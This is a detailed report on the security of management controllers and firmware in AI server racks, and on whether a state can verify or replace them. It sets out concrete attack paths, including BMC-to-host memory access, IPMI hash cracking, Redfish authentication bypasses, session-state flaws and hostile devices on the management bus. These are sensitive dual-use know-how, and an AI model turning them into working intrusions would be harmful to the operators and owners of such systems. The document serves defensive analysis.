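# Management controllers and device firmware in AI clusters: whether a state can verify or replace them

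## The firmware in an AI server rack

Firmware is software that is stored on a device's own chips and runs below the operating system, often before the operating system has started. In a laptop, the program that starts the machine is firmware, and the drive and the network card each run some of their own. A server built for artificial intelligence has much more. Its GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic), network cards and even power supplies contain small computers with their own programs. The people who train models on the server log in to the operating system and hardly ever see the firmware beneath it, which came with the machine.

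The program with the widest powers runs on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server board. The BMC lets an operator remotely switch the server on and off, read its temperatures, open a console, choose what it boots from and install new firmware on its other parts. Operators need this kind of control to run a hall of several thousand servers. CISA (2023), the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, describes BMCs as trusted components that operate separately from the operating system and keep working when the system is off. Operators reach them over a management network, separate from the network that carries the server's workload traffic. Nvidia, the American company that designs the GPUs in many of the largest AI clusters, adds a second controller on the GPU board, the HGX management controller (HMC), which the BMC communicates with.

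Firmware in a GPU starts the chip, manages its heat and power, and helps run its links to other GPUs. A network adapter moves data between servers, constantly during a training run, and its firmware directs that traffic with little help from the main processors. A data-processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system. Each of Nvidia's DPUs, called BlueField, also has its own BMC.

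A state that buys such a cluster from abroad can own it outright. In Nvidia's standard large installation, described in *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, the customer owns and manages the hardware on its own premises. But Nvidia writes or collects the firmware, signs it, and distributes new versions through its support portal. Whoever controls the firmware could in principle halt a national AI project that depends on those machines, copy the trained model or spoil a training run, and the operating system might show no sign of it. Neal Ziring, technical director of the cybersecurity directorate at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, called BMC firmware "highly privileged" and warned that attackers can use it to control a critical server remotely "while bypassing traditional security tools". His warning deserves some weight because the NSA both defends American systems and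 breaks into foreign ones.

### What "signed" and "closed" mean

Signed firmware is firmware that a device accepts only if it carries a valid signature. The supplier computes a cryptographic hash of the finished program, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes, and signs the hash with a private key. The device holds the matching public key, or a hash of it. Before installing or starting the program, the device recomputes the program's hash and uses the public key to check the signature against it. Nvidia includes "prod-signed" in the names of many of its firmware packages for AI racks. The release notes for its DGX GB200 rack (NVIDIA, 2026) also list a public key and a certificate beside one of the packages, which a customer can use to confirm where the package came from.

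A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved this exact program, but not that the program is safe. Signature checks also restrict what the machine's owner can install. A state that wrote better firmware for its own server could not install it on a device that enforces the check unless the supplier agreed to sign the firmware or had left some way to load the state's own key.

Firmware is closed when its supplier ships the machine code but keeps the source code, the version that programmers write and read. A buyer can still analyze the machine code with reverse-engineering tools, but this is slow and involves much guesswork. Whether firmware is closed is independent of whether it is signed. Several server makers now build their BMC software on OpenBMC, an open-source project, and they can sign the firmware they build from it.

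### Three risks

Three different things can go wrong, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about another.

Accidental flaws are programming mistakes that anyone who finds them may exploit. They are not rare. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits for BMC firmware used in data centres. Every machine running the same firmware version has the same flaws, so one discovery can expose a whole fleet. The supplier normally wants the flaw fixed as much as the buyer does, and it issues the patch.

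Tampering means altering the firmware on particular machines, whether in the factory, in transit, in the data centre, or over the network through an accidental flaw. The altered firmware differs from the version the supplier published and from the firmware on neighbouring machines. A defender can look for this difference, for instance through attestation, in which a device reports a signed hash of the firmware it has loaded.

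A supplier could deliberately put a hostile function into its official release, by choice or on its government's orders, and sign the result. Every machine would then carry the same validly signed image, and every comparison with the supplier's reference values would match. The state would have to understand the program itself to detect the function, and could rule it out only by no longer running the supplier's program. Whether a given supplier would do this, as opposed to whether it could, depends on the companies and governments involved. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell sabotage from an accident, since a supplier that wanted access could leave a flaw that looks like a mistake.

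### Counting one rack

Nvidia's DGX GB200 NVL72 is a useful example of how much firmware a state would have to check, because the company publishes the firmware versions for each part. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware*, each rack holds 18 compute trays, each with two Grace main processors and four Blackwell GPUs, for a total of 72 GPUs. A compute tray is equivalent to a server in an ordinary data centre, and here it counts as one node. Nine switch trays carry traffic between the GPUs over Nvidia's NVLink connections. Eight power shelves, with six power supplies each, power the rack, which draws about 120 kilowatts. Two more switches at the top of the rack connect the BMCs to the management network.

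NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Previous Releases* lists ten components for a compute tray, ten for a switch tray, and four lines of power-shelf firmware under release 1.3.6. The table below shows the tray components and, in the last column, the number of different versions of each that NVIDIA issued over six successive releases.

| Tray | Entry in Nvidia's list | What it is | Versions in six releases |
|---|---|---|---|
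| Compute | BMC | Management controller of the tray | 3 |
| Compute | HMC | Management controller of the GPU board | 3 |
| Compute | BMC EROT, HMC EROT | External roots of trust: separate chips that check the two controllers' firmware | 2 each |
| Compute | HMC CPLD | Small programmable logic chip | 1 |
| Compute | SMR | Larger programmable logic chip (FPGA) | 5 |
| Compute | SBIOS | Boot firmware of the main processors | 4 |
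| Compute | GPU | Firmware of the four GPUs | 5 |
| Compute | CX7 | ConnectX-7 network adapters | 6 |
| Compute | BF3 | BlueField-3 DPUs | 5 |
| Switch | BMC | Management controller of the tray | 6 |
| Switch | BMC EROT, EROT | External roots of trust | 2 each |
| Switch | SMR | Programmable logic chip (FPGA) | 1 |
| Switch | SBIOS | Boot firmware of the tray's processor | 2 |
| Switch | CPLD1 to CPLD4 | Small programmable logic chips | 2, 4, 3 and 2 |
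| Switch | NVOS | The switch's operating system | 6 |

Nvidia's glossary expands SMR as a kind of read-only memory, but the release notes list the same version numbers beside the label FPGA, a chip that loads a file to configure its circuits. NVOS is strictly an operating system. The count includes it because Nvidia delivers it in the same release as the rest and because, to someone using the GPUs, it is one more program running underneath their own software.

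Count each named component once per tray and the sum is short:

18 compute trays × 10 + 9 switch trays × 10 = 270 images per rack

A firmware image here means the complete program as a device stores it. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 25,000 compute trays and, with one switch tray for every two compute trays, 12,500 switch trays. If each tray has ten images, the cluster has 375,000.

This count is low because it treats each group of devices as one, although a compute tray has four GPUs, four ConnectX-7 adapters and two BlueField cards. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* guide reproduces the update tool's list of firmware versions for each type of tray. The list has 33 entries for a compute tray and 15 with version numbers for a switch tray. On that basis, a rack with 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays has 729 entries, and a 100,000-GPU cluster has about a million. Five entries per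 compute tray appear to hold settings rather than programs, and excluding them leaves 639 per rack.

Neither figure includes the power shelves, whose eight controllers and 48 power supplies add another 56 devices with firmware to each rack. The longer count also omits some devices inside the trays. Each compute tray has five solid-state drives, which run firmware but don't appear in the readout. Ubuntu's *NVIDIA DGX GB200 NVL72*, a record of the hardware that Ubuntu's testers certified, includes an Intel network adapter that is missing from Nvidia's release list. A BlueField card counts once, although it runs adapter firmware, an operating system and a BMC. So 270 is a safe minimum, and the true number depends mostly on what one counts as a separate component.

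The 20 tray components and four power entries account for about two dozen distinct programs, and the rest of these images are copies. NVIDIA's *Overview* to the same update guide shows the whole rack taking its firmware from ten package files. Early 2025 versions of five of those files totalled about a quarter of a gigabyte. A state therefore has two jobs. Its experts must establish what the two dozen programs do, which is slow but needs doing only once per version. It must also establish that several hundred thousand devices are running those programs and no others, which depends on automated comparison and on how far it can trust the devices' reports. A larger cluster adds only to the second job, because fourteen hundred racks run the same two dozen programs as one rack.

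### How often it changes

Each new version of the firmware needs its own examination, and new versions come out often. Nvidia issued release 1.0 for this rack on 9 June 2025 and release 1.3.6 on 24 March 2026, with four others in between. The July 2025 release changed 17 of the 20 tray components, September's changed 11, November's six, January's seven and March's five, for a total of 46 changes in nine and a half months. A team examining every tray program from the first release onwards would have had 66 versions to review, though an update to a program it already knew should take less work than a new one. The gaps between releases ran from 45 to 74 days, so a review that took two months would often have finished just as the next release arrived.

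The network adapter firmware, the switch BMC and NVOS changed in every release, and the GPU firmware changed in all but one. The HMC's small logic chip and the switch's FPGA never changed. The compute tray's BMC firmware stayed the same from September 2025 to March 2026, so a reviewer would have had some time to examine the most privileged program in the tray.

The GB200 firmware kept changing despite the falling numbers. By July 2026 it had reached 1.3.10, according to NVIDIA's *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (2026), a component list for the company's large installations, and the compute tray's BMC firmware had changed again. The GB300, the successor rack with the same tray layout, has its own firmware series. NVIDIA's *DGX GB300 Previous Releases* also lists six releases. Between releases 1.0.12 and 2.0.0, 14 of the 19 tray components named in the newer release changed.

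A state could study one firmware release thoroughly and stay on it for a while, but it would miss later fixes. Release 1.3.6, for example, fixed a fault in the GPU firmware that could hang the GPU driver after about 67 days of continuous running, because code that manages the NVLink connections mishandled an overflow. An operator who had stayed on the previous release would have had to restart machines on a schedule or accept the hangs. The same release fixed a timing error between the driver and the GPU firmware that caused overheating problems. Security patches also come in new releases, so a state that stays on an old one keeps every accidental flaw that outsiders have since learned about.

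The firmware and software versions also depend on each other. Nvidia tells operators to use its latest combination of firmware and software on all devices. Release 1.3.6 supports only version 7.4.0 or later of the company's server operating system, and the release notes list only one tested path to release 1.3.6, from the release immediately before it. A state that skipped several releases while its reviewers worked would be off the tested path when it tried to catch up. Installing one BMC package takes 13 minutes in the update guide's example, and the operator has to cut and restore the tray's power after updating each component.

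### Who supplies the layers

Nvidia is the most important supplier in this rack. It designs the GPUs, the main processors and the NVLink switches, and it issues the signed packages. Ubuntu's certification record also lists Nvidia as the source of the boot firmware, which in many other servers comes from a specialist company. The network adapters and DPUs still appear in the operating system as products of Mellanox, an Israeli company that Nvidia bought in 2020.

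AMI, another American company, is the best-known specialist of that kind. It sells MegaRAC, a BMC program that many server makers resell in their machines under their own names, so a flaw in it can affect several manufacturers' products at once. MegaRAC does not appear in Nvidia's release list for the GB200, but it may still run on an AI cluster's storage and management servers, or in clusters that do not use Nvidia's own racks.

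Most of the world's BMC chips, which run the BMC software, come from ASPEED, a fairly small Taiwanese company. ASPEED held 70 percent of the world market in November 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024), and DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade paper, also describes it as dominating the sector. The 70 percent figure is two years old, but ASPEED Technology (2026) still calls itself the global leader. Its 2024 revenue was NT$6.46 billion, roughly US$200 million, which is tiny compared with the value of the servers that depend on its parts. ASPEED designs its chips and has other companies make them. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that TSMC, also in Taiwan, would manufacture its next BMC chip, the AST2700. Nuvoton is an alternative supplier, and it expects its BMC business to grow faster in 2027 than in 2026 as cloud companies and startups become customers (Liu, 2026). Nuvoton is also Taiwanese,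 so a buyer who switched to it would still depend on a company in Taiwan.

ASPEED counted 87 BMCs in a GB200 rack in 2024 and about 71 a year later, compared with 12 or 15 in a rack of the older H100 servers. Nvidia's hardware description implies 81 controllers. Each of the 18 compute trays has four (a BMC, an HMC and a BMC on each of its two BlueField cards), and the switch trays have the other nine. The counts probably differ because they define a BMC differently. By any of these counts, a rack that looks like 18 servers has several times as many management controllers.

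The power-shelf firmware in the GB200 list is for equipment from Delta, a Taiwanese maker of power supplies. Nvidia notes that several vendors supply the shelves, and its July 2026 component list adds a second Taiwanese one, LiteOn. The rack's firmware and management hardware therefore come almost entirely from the United States and Taiwan, with network technology of Israeli origin. For most governments, every layer is imported. The United States also imports the BMC chips and power equipment, but the company that holds the main signing keys is subject to US law.

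### How large one of these programs is

Two dozen programs sounds manageable until one looks at the size of a single one. In *Broken Trust*, a 2026 conference talk, Matrosov and Pagani (2026), in *Broken Trust*, of the firmware security company Binarly, compared a BMC image with other software, and the results are sobering:

| Program | Lines of decompiled C | Lines of assembly |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite, a widely used database | 183,000 | 438,000 |
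| Linux kernel 6.18, default configuration | 6.5 million | 19.9 million |
| Laptop boot firmware | 7.1 million | 30.1 million |
| BMC image | 8.9 million | 25.9 million |

Matrosov and Pagani did not have all the original source code, so they measured the code a reverse engineer would have to read. They loaded the finished programs into IDA Pro, a standard tool for taking machine code apart, used it to produce an assembly listing and a reconstruction in the C programming language, and counted the lines of each with the program scc. Reconstructed C is longer than the original in some places and shorter in others, and it lacks the comments and most of the meaningful names that make source code readable. The 8.9 million figure is therefore more reliable as a comparison with the Linux kernel, which was measured the same way, than as an estimate of the source code's length.

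The BMC total also includes the program that starts the controller, a Linux kernel and the software libraries on top, which is partly why a BMC image is larger than a Linux kernel alone. Much of this is open-source code that thousands of people outside the supplier have read. A reviewer could skip a good share of the 8.9 million lines if the supplier disclosed exactly which versions it had built from and what it had changed, and if the reviewer could confirm that the disclosure matched the machine code on the chip.

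## How a management controller and its server reach each other

Those 8.9 million lines run on a complete computer. A BMC has its own processor, memory, flash storage and operating system, and usually its own network port. For iLO, the BMC that HPE builds into its servers, Synacktiv's *Turning your BMC into a revolving door* (2018) lists a dedicated ARM processor, memory chip, flash chip and network interface. A BMC draws power from a standby circuit that stays live when the server is off.

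Moore says in *Lights Out*, a talk at the 2026 Black Hat security conference, that when an engineer connects a server to power, the BMC starts and answers on the network before anyone presses the power button. The host starts later, and some makers document how to read its processors' registers even while it is off. Only cutting the power stops the BMC. On the GB200, the BMC can also cut the power to its own tray. In the rack's user guide, NVIDIA (2025) documents a BMC command that imitates pulling out the power cord, and a setting that leaves the host off when power returns.

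A BMC has power over a server's operating system much like the operating system's power over programs. The operating system starts programs, can stop them and controls their access to the hardware. The BMC controls when the host runs and which disk it boots from, and it can send keystrokes that appear to come from the host's keyboard. Security software on the host runs on the host's processors, so it cannot monitor what the BMC is doing.

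### From the controller into the host

Operators use a BMC's remote console to see a server's screen and type on its keyboard from another building. *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller's Kind Approach to the RAM* (Iooss, 2019), a study for ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, describes a Dell server whose BMC emulates a USB keyboard and mouse. Access to the console is enough to take over many hosts. The NVIDIA team that found the 18 BMC vulnerabilities used the console to change the options a host's boot loader used to start the operating system, and reached a command line without a host account.

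Secure boot was off on that machine, but the team could have turned it off from the host's setup menu unless the owner had put a password on the menu. The defence therefore requires both secure boot and a locked setup menu. The boot loader usually needs a lock too, because secure boot checks the signatures on programs but often ignores the options passed to them. Rapid7's *A Penetration Tester's Guide to IPMI and BMCs* points out that the attacker also has to restart the host, unless an administrator has left the console logged in. A restart during a training run interrupts the job, but large clusters lose nodes to ordinary faults often enough that one more may not attract attention.

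A BMC can also present a file to the host as a disk, which operators use to install operating systems remotely. Nvidia's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* covers both this function and the remote console on DGX H100 servers. An attacker can use this function to boot the host from a rescue disk, then copy or alter whatever is on its drives. Disk encryption prevents that as long as the rescue system cannot obtain the key. The drive in the machine that Nvidia's team attacked was unencrypted. Secure boot offers limited protection because it accepts any boot image signed with a key the host trusts, which on most servers includes standard Linux installation disks. The owner therefore also has to lock the choice of boot device.

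Dell's BMCs supply code to the host by design. Moore describes a set of small virtual disks that the BMC presents at start-up, containing privileged programs that the host's processors run before the operating system loads. Anyone who takes over the BMC also controls the contents of those disks.

Some boards connect the BMC to the flash chip that stores the host's boot firmware and its settings, so that operators can repair a host that no longer starts. Nvidia's team found a BMC interface that could read and write this chip directly, and used it to turn off secure boot. Hardware write protection on the chip would have stopped them, but a setup menu password probably would not, because it protects only the menu. A root of trust that checks the firmware before the host starts would catch altered code, but it may not cover the settings, which owners legitimately change.

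The GB200 has a hardware write-protection setting for critical components, and Nvidia recommends turning it on after each update. The setting guards against accidental changes and against accounts without administrator rights. But administrators turn it on and off through the BMC, so it offers little protection against someone who already has administrator rights there.

### Reading and writing the host's memory

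The most powerful route, direct memory access (DMA), needs no restart. It lets a device read and write the host's main memory without involving the host's processors. Network cards and GPUs need DMA for speed, and some BMCs have it too. HPE's iLO 4, for example, can reach the host's memory through a 16-megabyte window. In Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device*, a researcher loaded modified firmware onto an iLO 4 and connected it to PCILeech, a tool for attacking a computer through its memory. Within two minutes and 38 seconds, PCILeech had found the running Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and inserted code into it.

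The read speed was about one megabyte per second. Reading a terabyte at that rate would take more than eleven days, so an attacker would be unlikely to copy a large model this way. But passwords and encryption keys are small enough to read quickly, and code inserted into the kernel could send data out by faster routes.

Disk encryption does not close this path, because a running machine has to keep the key in memory. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread in 2017, encrypted the index of files on its victims' disks and left the key in memory. In *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4*, Czarny, Gazet and Guinet (2019) read the key through the BMC of an HP server and reversed the encryption.

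The IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) can block the BMC's access to the server's main memory, because it restricts which parts each device may reach. The host has to configure it to keep the BMC out. Moore warns that some hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines, set up the IOMMU in a way that still exposes the virtual machines' memory to the BMC.

Not every BMC can reach host memory. Iooss looked for a route on Dell's iDRAC 8, starting with full control of the BMC, and examined its virtual USB devices, a programmable logic chip and its links to PCIe, the bus that connects a server's cards to its processors. None led to host memory, although one small controller close to the PCIe bus remained unexplained. Moore credits Iooss in slides with having read host memory on Dell hardware, but Iooss's paper reports the opposite, so the slides are wrong unless the talk that accompanied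 the paper went further. On servers with ASPEED chips, according to Moore, an attacker must first clear protection settings and restart the host, and the newer AST2600 chip is harder to use this way than earlier ones. A state can't assume that the BMCs in the servers it buys can reach host memory, or that they can't, and would have to test each model.

A BMC can also slow a job down without running any code on the host. Moore catalogued 1,498 entries for commands that affect the host in BMC firmware from 19 vendors, 252 of which directly reach the host's processors, memory or boot-firmware chip. On AMD servers, BMCs from six vendors offer commands that change the processor's power limit or throttle its memory, which have legitimate uses in managing heat. Secure boot and disk encryption do not affect these commands, and a researcher whose training run has slowed down would probably suspect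 the cooling or their own code first.

### From the host into the controller

Software on the host contacts the BMC for ordinary tasks, such as reading temperatures or resetting a forgotten BMC password. It uses a local command channel on the server board, usually KCS. This channel requires no BMC password. Rapid7 described in 2013 how an administrator on a host running Linux, Windows or DOS could use it to create a BMC administrator account. That account remains on the BMC even if the owner later wipes the host's disks.

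Little has changed since. OpenBMC gives commands on this channel administrator rights because, as Moore explains, the channel has no login session that could set lower ones. The project provides a filter that restricts commands, but each operator has to turn it on. Lenovo lets the owner choose the level of rights. HPE's BMC has a separate local channel that automatically logs host programs in with full administrator rights, which HPE supplies as a feature.

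The design made sense when one person owned and ran the whole server. It fails when different people control the host and the management controller. When a cloud service rents out entire servers, for example, the customer is the host's administrator but should not control firmware that the next customer will depend on. Some providers disable the channel for this reason. A national AI cluster has the same problem if hundreds of researchers and contractors have administrator rights on its nodes.

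Older ASPEED chips have a vulnerability in the hardware, below any BMC software. Andrew Jeffery, Stewart Smith and three others found it and nicknamed it Pantsdown. *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) describes it. The AST2400 and AST2500 contain hardware bridges between the host and the BMC's internal bus. ASPEED added them so that engineers could recover a BMC during development or a host could control the chip when the BMC had no firmware. The bridges are on when the chip first receives power, and if the BMC's firmware leaves them on, an administrator on the host can read and write any address in the BMC's memory.

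That gives the host complete control of the BMC. A host administrator can copy the BMC's firmware, replace it with a modified version, change the password of a running BMC directly in memory, or stop its processor until someone disconnects the power. The flaw affected OpenBMC and the firmware from AMI and Supermicro, on servers with both Intel-compatible and IBM processors. Supermicro acknowledged the flaw in *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities* and promised further information on affected products.

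Firmware can disable the bridges but not remove them, because they are part of the silicon. On one bridge, the switch that blocked writing still allowed reading, and blocking both also disabled functions that some hosts used, including control of their serial ports. Some server designs relied on the bridges, so OpenBMC left each maker to opt in to the fix, and on some machines the host's firmware also needed a patch. One kind of BMC reset could reopen the bridges until the firmware closed them again. Jeffery, Smith and the others had not investigated ASPEED's other chips, and Moore notes that affected chips kept shipping for years. A new AI cluster is more likely to have affected chips in its storage and support servers than in its GPU nodes.

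### Why separate networks are not enough

Even with a separate management network, each BMC shares a circuit board with a host on the other network. An attacker who gains administrator rights on one node, for example through a flaw in training software, can use the local channel to take control of that node's BMC. That BMC is on the management network, so the attacker can then try to log in to the other BMCs from it. From each BMC the attacker compromises, the routes described above lead into its host.

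In *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, Moore's company, runZero, advertises a second version of the talk and promises to show how attackers can use this path to "completely neutralize network segmentation" and take over a whole fleet. In its advisory on the same research, runZero writes only that the flaws "may enable" such a bypass. The cautious wording is the better guide because, although an attacker often needs no flaw to move from host to BMC, moving from one BMC to the next requires a shared password, a weakness in the login, or a network that lets BMCs contact each other freely.

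The management network in a GB200 rack connects the BMCs, the power shelves and the servers that administer the cluster. An attacker who gets onto that network from one tray could therefore try to attack the rack's power equipment as well as its computers.

The tray's designers have also added other links between the BMC and the host. In the GB200's switch trays, an internal Ethernet link connects the BMC to the main processor, although NVIDIA describes the BMC as keeping management distinct from the rest of the switch. For the compute tray, OpenBMC developers wrote code that lets the host's boot firmware find the BMC's Redfish service, and they tested it on a GB200 platform. These links are not necessarily flaws, and Redfish can require a login where the older channel does not, but they do not appear on the map of either network.

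In many servers, the BMC can share the host's network card over a connection called NC-SI. The card sorts incoming traffic by hardware address and network tag. Traffic for both the BMC and the host then travels over one cable, through a switch port whose access rules were written for the server. The board's designer decides whether the BMC can share the card, often years before anyone plans the data centre. On boards that support both shared and separate connections, a BMC command can switch between them. Dell, Lenovo and Cisco reserve this command for administrators, while Huawei also lets operators, a lower rank, use it. The GB200's compute trays avoid the problem of a shared port because they have dedicated management ports.

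### The bus that connects the parts

Inside the chassis, the BMC exchanges messages with network cards, power supplies, GPU boards and other parts over a management bus. It requests each part's identity, temperature and firmware version. The part returns a record that includes the lengths and counts of the data in it, such as the length of the part's name or the number of sensors it has.

This lets a malicious device attack the BMC. If the BMC reserves space for 100 bytes and a device supplies 200 with a false length, code that doesn't check the length properly writes the extra bytes over neighbouring memory. A carefully built record can use this to make the BMC run the device's instructions. Moore found such errors in the code that parses these records and in the firmware update code, which processed lengths before checking the signature. In the systems Moore describes, the bus provides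 no authentication, so the BMC trusts any device plugged into it.

The attacker in this case needs neither a network connection nor an account on the host. Moore suggests the attacker could use a counterfeit part, a second-hand riser card (a small board that holds other cards), or a network card with already compromised firmware. This makes buying spare parts a security problem for a state. A cluster with 100,000 GPUs in GB200 racks has 150,000 network adapters and DPUs, and its operators will replace many of them over several years. SPDM, the protocol that lets a device prove its identity, can help if the BMC runs it before trusting anything else from the device, but it would not help against a genuine card with exploitable firmware.

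### The GPU board's own controller

GPU boards often have their own management controller. The server's BMC usually collects the board's information and presents it to the operator along with its own, as described in *DSP2090*, guidance from DMTF, the industry body that maintains Redfish. OpenBMC's version is off by default and needs no special software on the second controller. According to OpenBMC's *Redfish Aggregation*, the operator can tell which controller a resource belongs to only by a prefix in its address.

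On the GB200, operators can manage Nvidia's HMC, which the user guide expands as "Host Management Controller", through the BMC. They can restart the HMC, return it to factory settings, clear its event log and update its firmware. Nvidia warns that forcing a restart can also restart the host or cause data loss. Similarly, for the DGX B300, a later eight-GPU server, Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support* tells operators to send updates for any component of the GPU tray through the BMC to a single target.

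One boundary remains between the two controllers. On the GB200 each has its own external root of trust, so a BMC administrator should be able to install HMC firmware only if it carries an acceptable signature. In September 2025 Nvidia disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-23337, that could let a BMC administrator gain administrator rights on the HMC and possibly run code there. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) lists affected versions for the GB200, GB300 and B300, and Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025) records that Nvidia issued an update on 16 September.

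Nvidia had already disclosed almost the same flaw in its previous generation. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) describes it in nearly identical words for eight-GPU Hopper boards, and classes it as an internal resource left exposed through debugging access. The earlier flaw has a severity score of 8.1 out of 10, while Tenable's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) gives the later one 6.7, or medium. Most of the gap arises because the earlier score counts the step from BMC to HMC as crossing a security boundary and the later one does not. Both scores also reflect that the attacker must already be a BMC administrator, a requirement that any host administrator can meet on a server whose local channel grants them those rights.

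## Recurring flaws in management controller software

An attacker who has reached only the management network, and has no account on any host, must get past the BMC's login. Researchers have published ways to do this since 2013. Most fall into five classes: a weakness in the design of IPMI itself, login checks that a request can skip, session records that the software mixes up, memory errors, and keys or passwords that many machines share. Suppliers fix individual bugs, but new ones of the same kinds keep appearing, often in code that several manufacturers share.

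### The IPMI login

IPMI 2.0, whose login procedure dates from 2004, requires the BMC to send a value calculated from the user's password before the caller has proved anything. The exchange has four steps:

1. The client asks to open a session and proposes cryptographic algorithms. The BMC accepts them and returns a session number.
2. The client sends a random number and the username it wants to log in with.
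3. The BMC replies with a random number of its own and a keyed hash (an HMAC), which it calculates from the details of the session with the user's password as the key.
4. The client checks that hash and sends back another, which proves that it knows the password too.

The hash in the third step has this form:

hash = HMAC(password; session numbers, random numbers, BMC identifier, role, username)

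An attacker can stop the login at that point. The messages contain everything in the formula except the password, so the attacker can try one candidate password after another on their own hardware until the result matches. The BMC receives only one unfinished login, so it has no failed attempts to count and does not lock the account. The flaw has been publicly listed as CVE-2013-4786 since 2013.

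The attacker needs a valid username, but many machines keep a factory name such as ADMIN or root. Even an unusual name offered little protection on the firmware that NVIDIA's researchers examined, because the BMC compared usernames character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. Its response time therefore revealed how much of a guess was right.

The same design determines how a BMC stores passwords. An ordinary login system keeps only a one-way hash of each password, so a thief who copies the database still has to guess the passwords. A BMC that supports IPMI needs the password itself as the key in step three, so it has to store the password in a form it can turn back into plain text. Encrypting the stored passwords helps only if an intruder can't get the encryption key. Lenovo's newer controllers protect it by keeping a separate key for each board in a secure chip. But Moore found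 that OpenBMC keeps its key material in a file beside the passwords. Supermicro compiles one fixed key into its firmware, so anyone who downloads the firmware can decrypt a password database exported from any machine that uses it. An intruder who controls one BMC can therefore often read its passwords and, if the whole cluster shares a password, log in to every BMC in the cluster.

No supplier can patch this and still follow the standard, because a BMC that withheld the hash would stop working with ordinary IPMI tools. An operator can turn IPMI off and use Redfish instead, or choose long, random passwords. IPMI 2.0 allows up to 20 characters, and 20 random letters and digits give about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities, far too many to search.

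Factory passwords are much weaker. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) describes tests by the security company Lava. Supermicro gives each machine its own password of exactly ten capital letters, so there are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. HPE's factory passwords are shorter, and a server with eight GPUs tried every possibility in 32 seconds. Lava also recovered factory passwords from two current Supermicro machines at an American company that rents out GPU servers, whose policy allowed such testing. The rental company closed the exposure, and Supermicro said it would consider longer passwords on future hardware.

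Two other IPMI weaknesses from 2013 depend on configuration. One is "Cipher 0", an option that turns off authentication, and the other is a login with an empty username. *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)* (2013), an alert from the US government's US-CERT, warned that many devices had Cipher 0 on by default. Of the 40,634 internet hosts that answered IPMI in Moore's 2026 scan, 697 (1.7 percent) completed a session without any password and 7,614 (18.7 percent) accepted a login with no username. After thirteen years of warnings, the most common weakness by far was still the one that is part of the IPMI standard, with 24,129 hosts (59.4 percent) sending a password hash.

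### Skipping the Redfish login

Redfish avoids the hash problem because it uses web requests and can encrypt them as websites do. However, it requires the BMC to run a web server, which brings the flaws common to web servers.

In 2023 the firmware security company Eclypsium reported flaws in the Redfish service of AMI's MegaRAC, including an authentication bypass, CVE-2023-34329. According to Eclypsium's *Lights Out Forever*, attackers could use the flaws together to run code without logging in and gain the highest rights on the device, either over the network or from a compromised host. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed another authentication bypass in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, which received the maximum severity score of 10.

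The 2025 flaw was in how MegaRAC checked whether a web request needed a login. The check relied on the content of one header, a line of information about the request that the sender writes. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) explains that an attacker could write a value there that made the BMC accept a request from the network without any credentials, so a strong password gave no protection. NIST, the American standards agency that maintains the national vulnerability database, describes the flaw as a remote bypass through the Redfish Host Interface, the part of Redfish meant for requests from the server's own host.

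Other companies' controllers have had the same kind of flaw. In April 2026 Cisco fixed ten vulnerabilities in its servers' management controller. The worst let a remote attacker without an account become an administrator, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026). In 2026 research, Moore reported five more defects in Redfish and web software. In three of them, the BMC inserts text from a request into a system command, so it runs whatever an attacker writes. An attacker can exploit one of those three without logging in.

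Moore still recommends turning IPMI off and using only Redfish, which would remove most of the routes he found. That seems right on present evidence, but attackers will presumably spend more effort on Redfish as IPMI disappears. Redfish is already more common, found on 67 percent of the 126,151 internet hosts in his scan, compared with 32 percent for IPMI.

### Sessions in the wrong state

BMC programmers have repeatedly left out some of the message checks that an IPMI login needs. During the login, the BMC keeps a session record of the chosen algorithms, the user, the role and the random numbers. Each step fills in part of this record and the next step relies on it, so the code has to refuse any message that arrives out of order or contradicts what the two sides have already agreed.

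OpenBMC had a severe flaw in 2021, CVE-2021-39296. In version 2.9, an attacker could use specially built IPMI messages to bypass authentication and take full control of the system. Intruder, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, lists the flaw with a severity score of 10. Google's security researchers found it in the program that handles IPMI over the network, and OpenBMC's developers needed five code changes to fix it.

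Moore, working with AI tools, found four related ways to break the sequence in 2026:

- Some BMC software checks the client's list of algorithms by the label on each entry but stores them by position. With the labels in the wrong order, the BMC can end up with a session whose authentication method is "none".
- Another implementation accepts the last message of the login even if the client never sent the one that names a user. The BMC then checks the proof against leftover or initial values in the record.
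- A client can repeat the message that names a user after the session has started, which can attach the session to another account or avoid the limit on its role.
- In one of Supermicro's login modes, and in OpenBMC, the BMC can end up checking the proof against a fixed key that is the same in every copy of the firmware.

In each case the cryptography works as designed, but the code applies it to the wrong data. A reviewer looking only for weak algorithms would miss these flaws. To find them, the reviewer has to trace how the record changes over several messages, including sequences that no legitimate client would send.

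Similar errors affect sessions after login. Each IPMI packet has two flags that show whether the sender encrypted and authenticated it. Moore found three separately written programs that checked these flags but not whether the client and BMC had agreed at login to use encryption and authentication. Anyone who knows the ID of an active session can therefore clear both flags and send commands with the logged-in user's rights. One of the programs increases the session ID by 16 each time, so an attacker can guess it without watching the network. Large clusters usually have monitoring software that polls BMCs all day, so an attacker would often find an active session.

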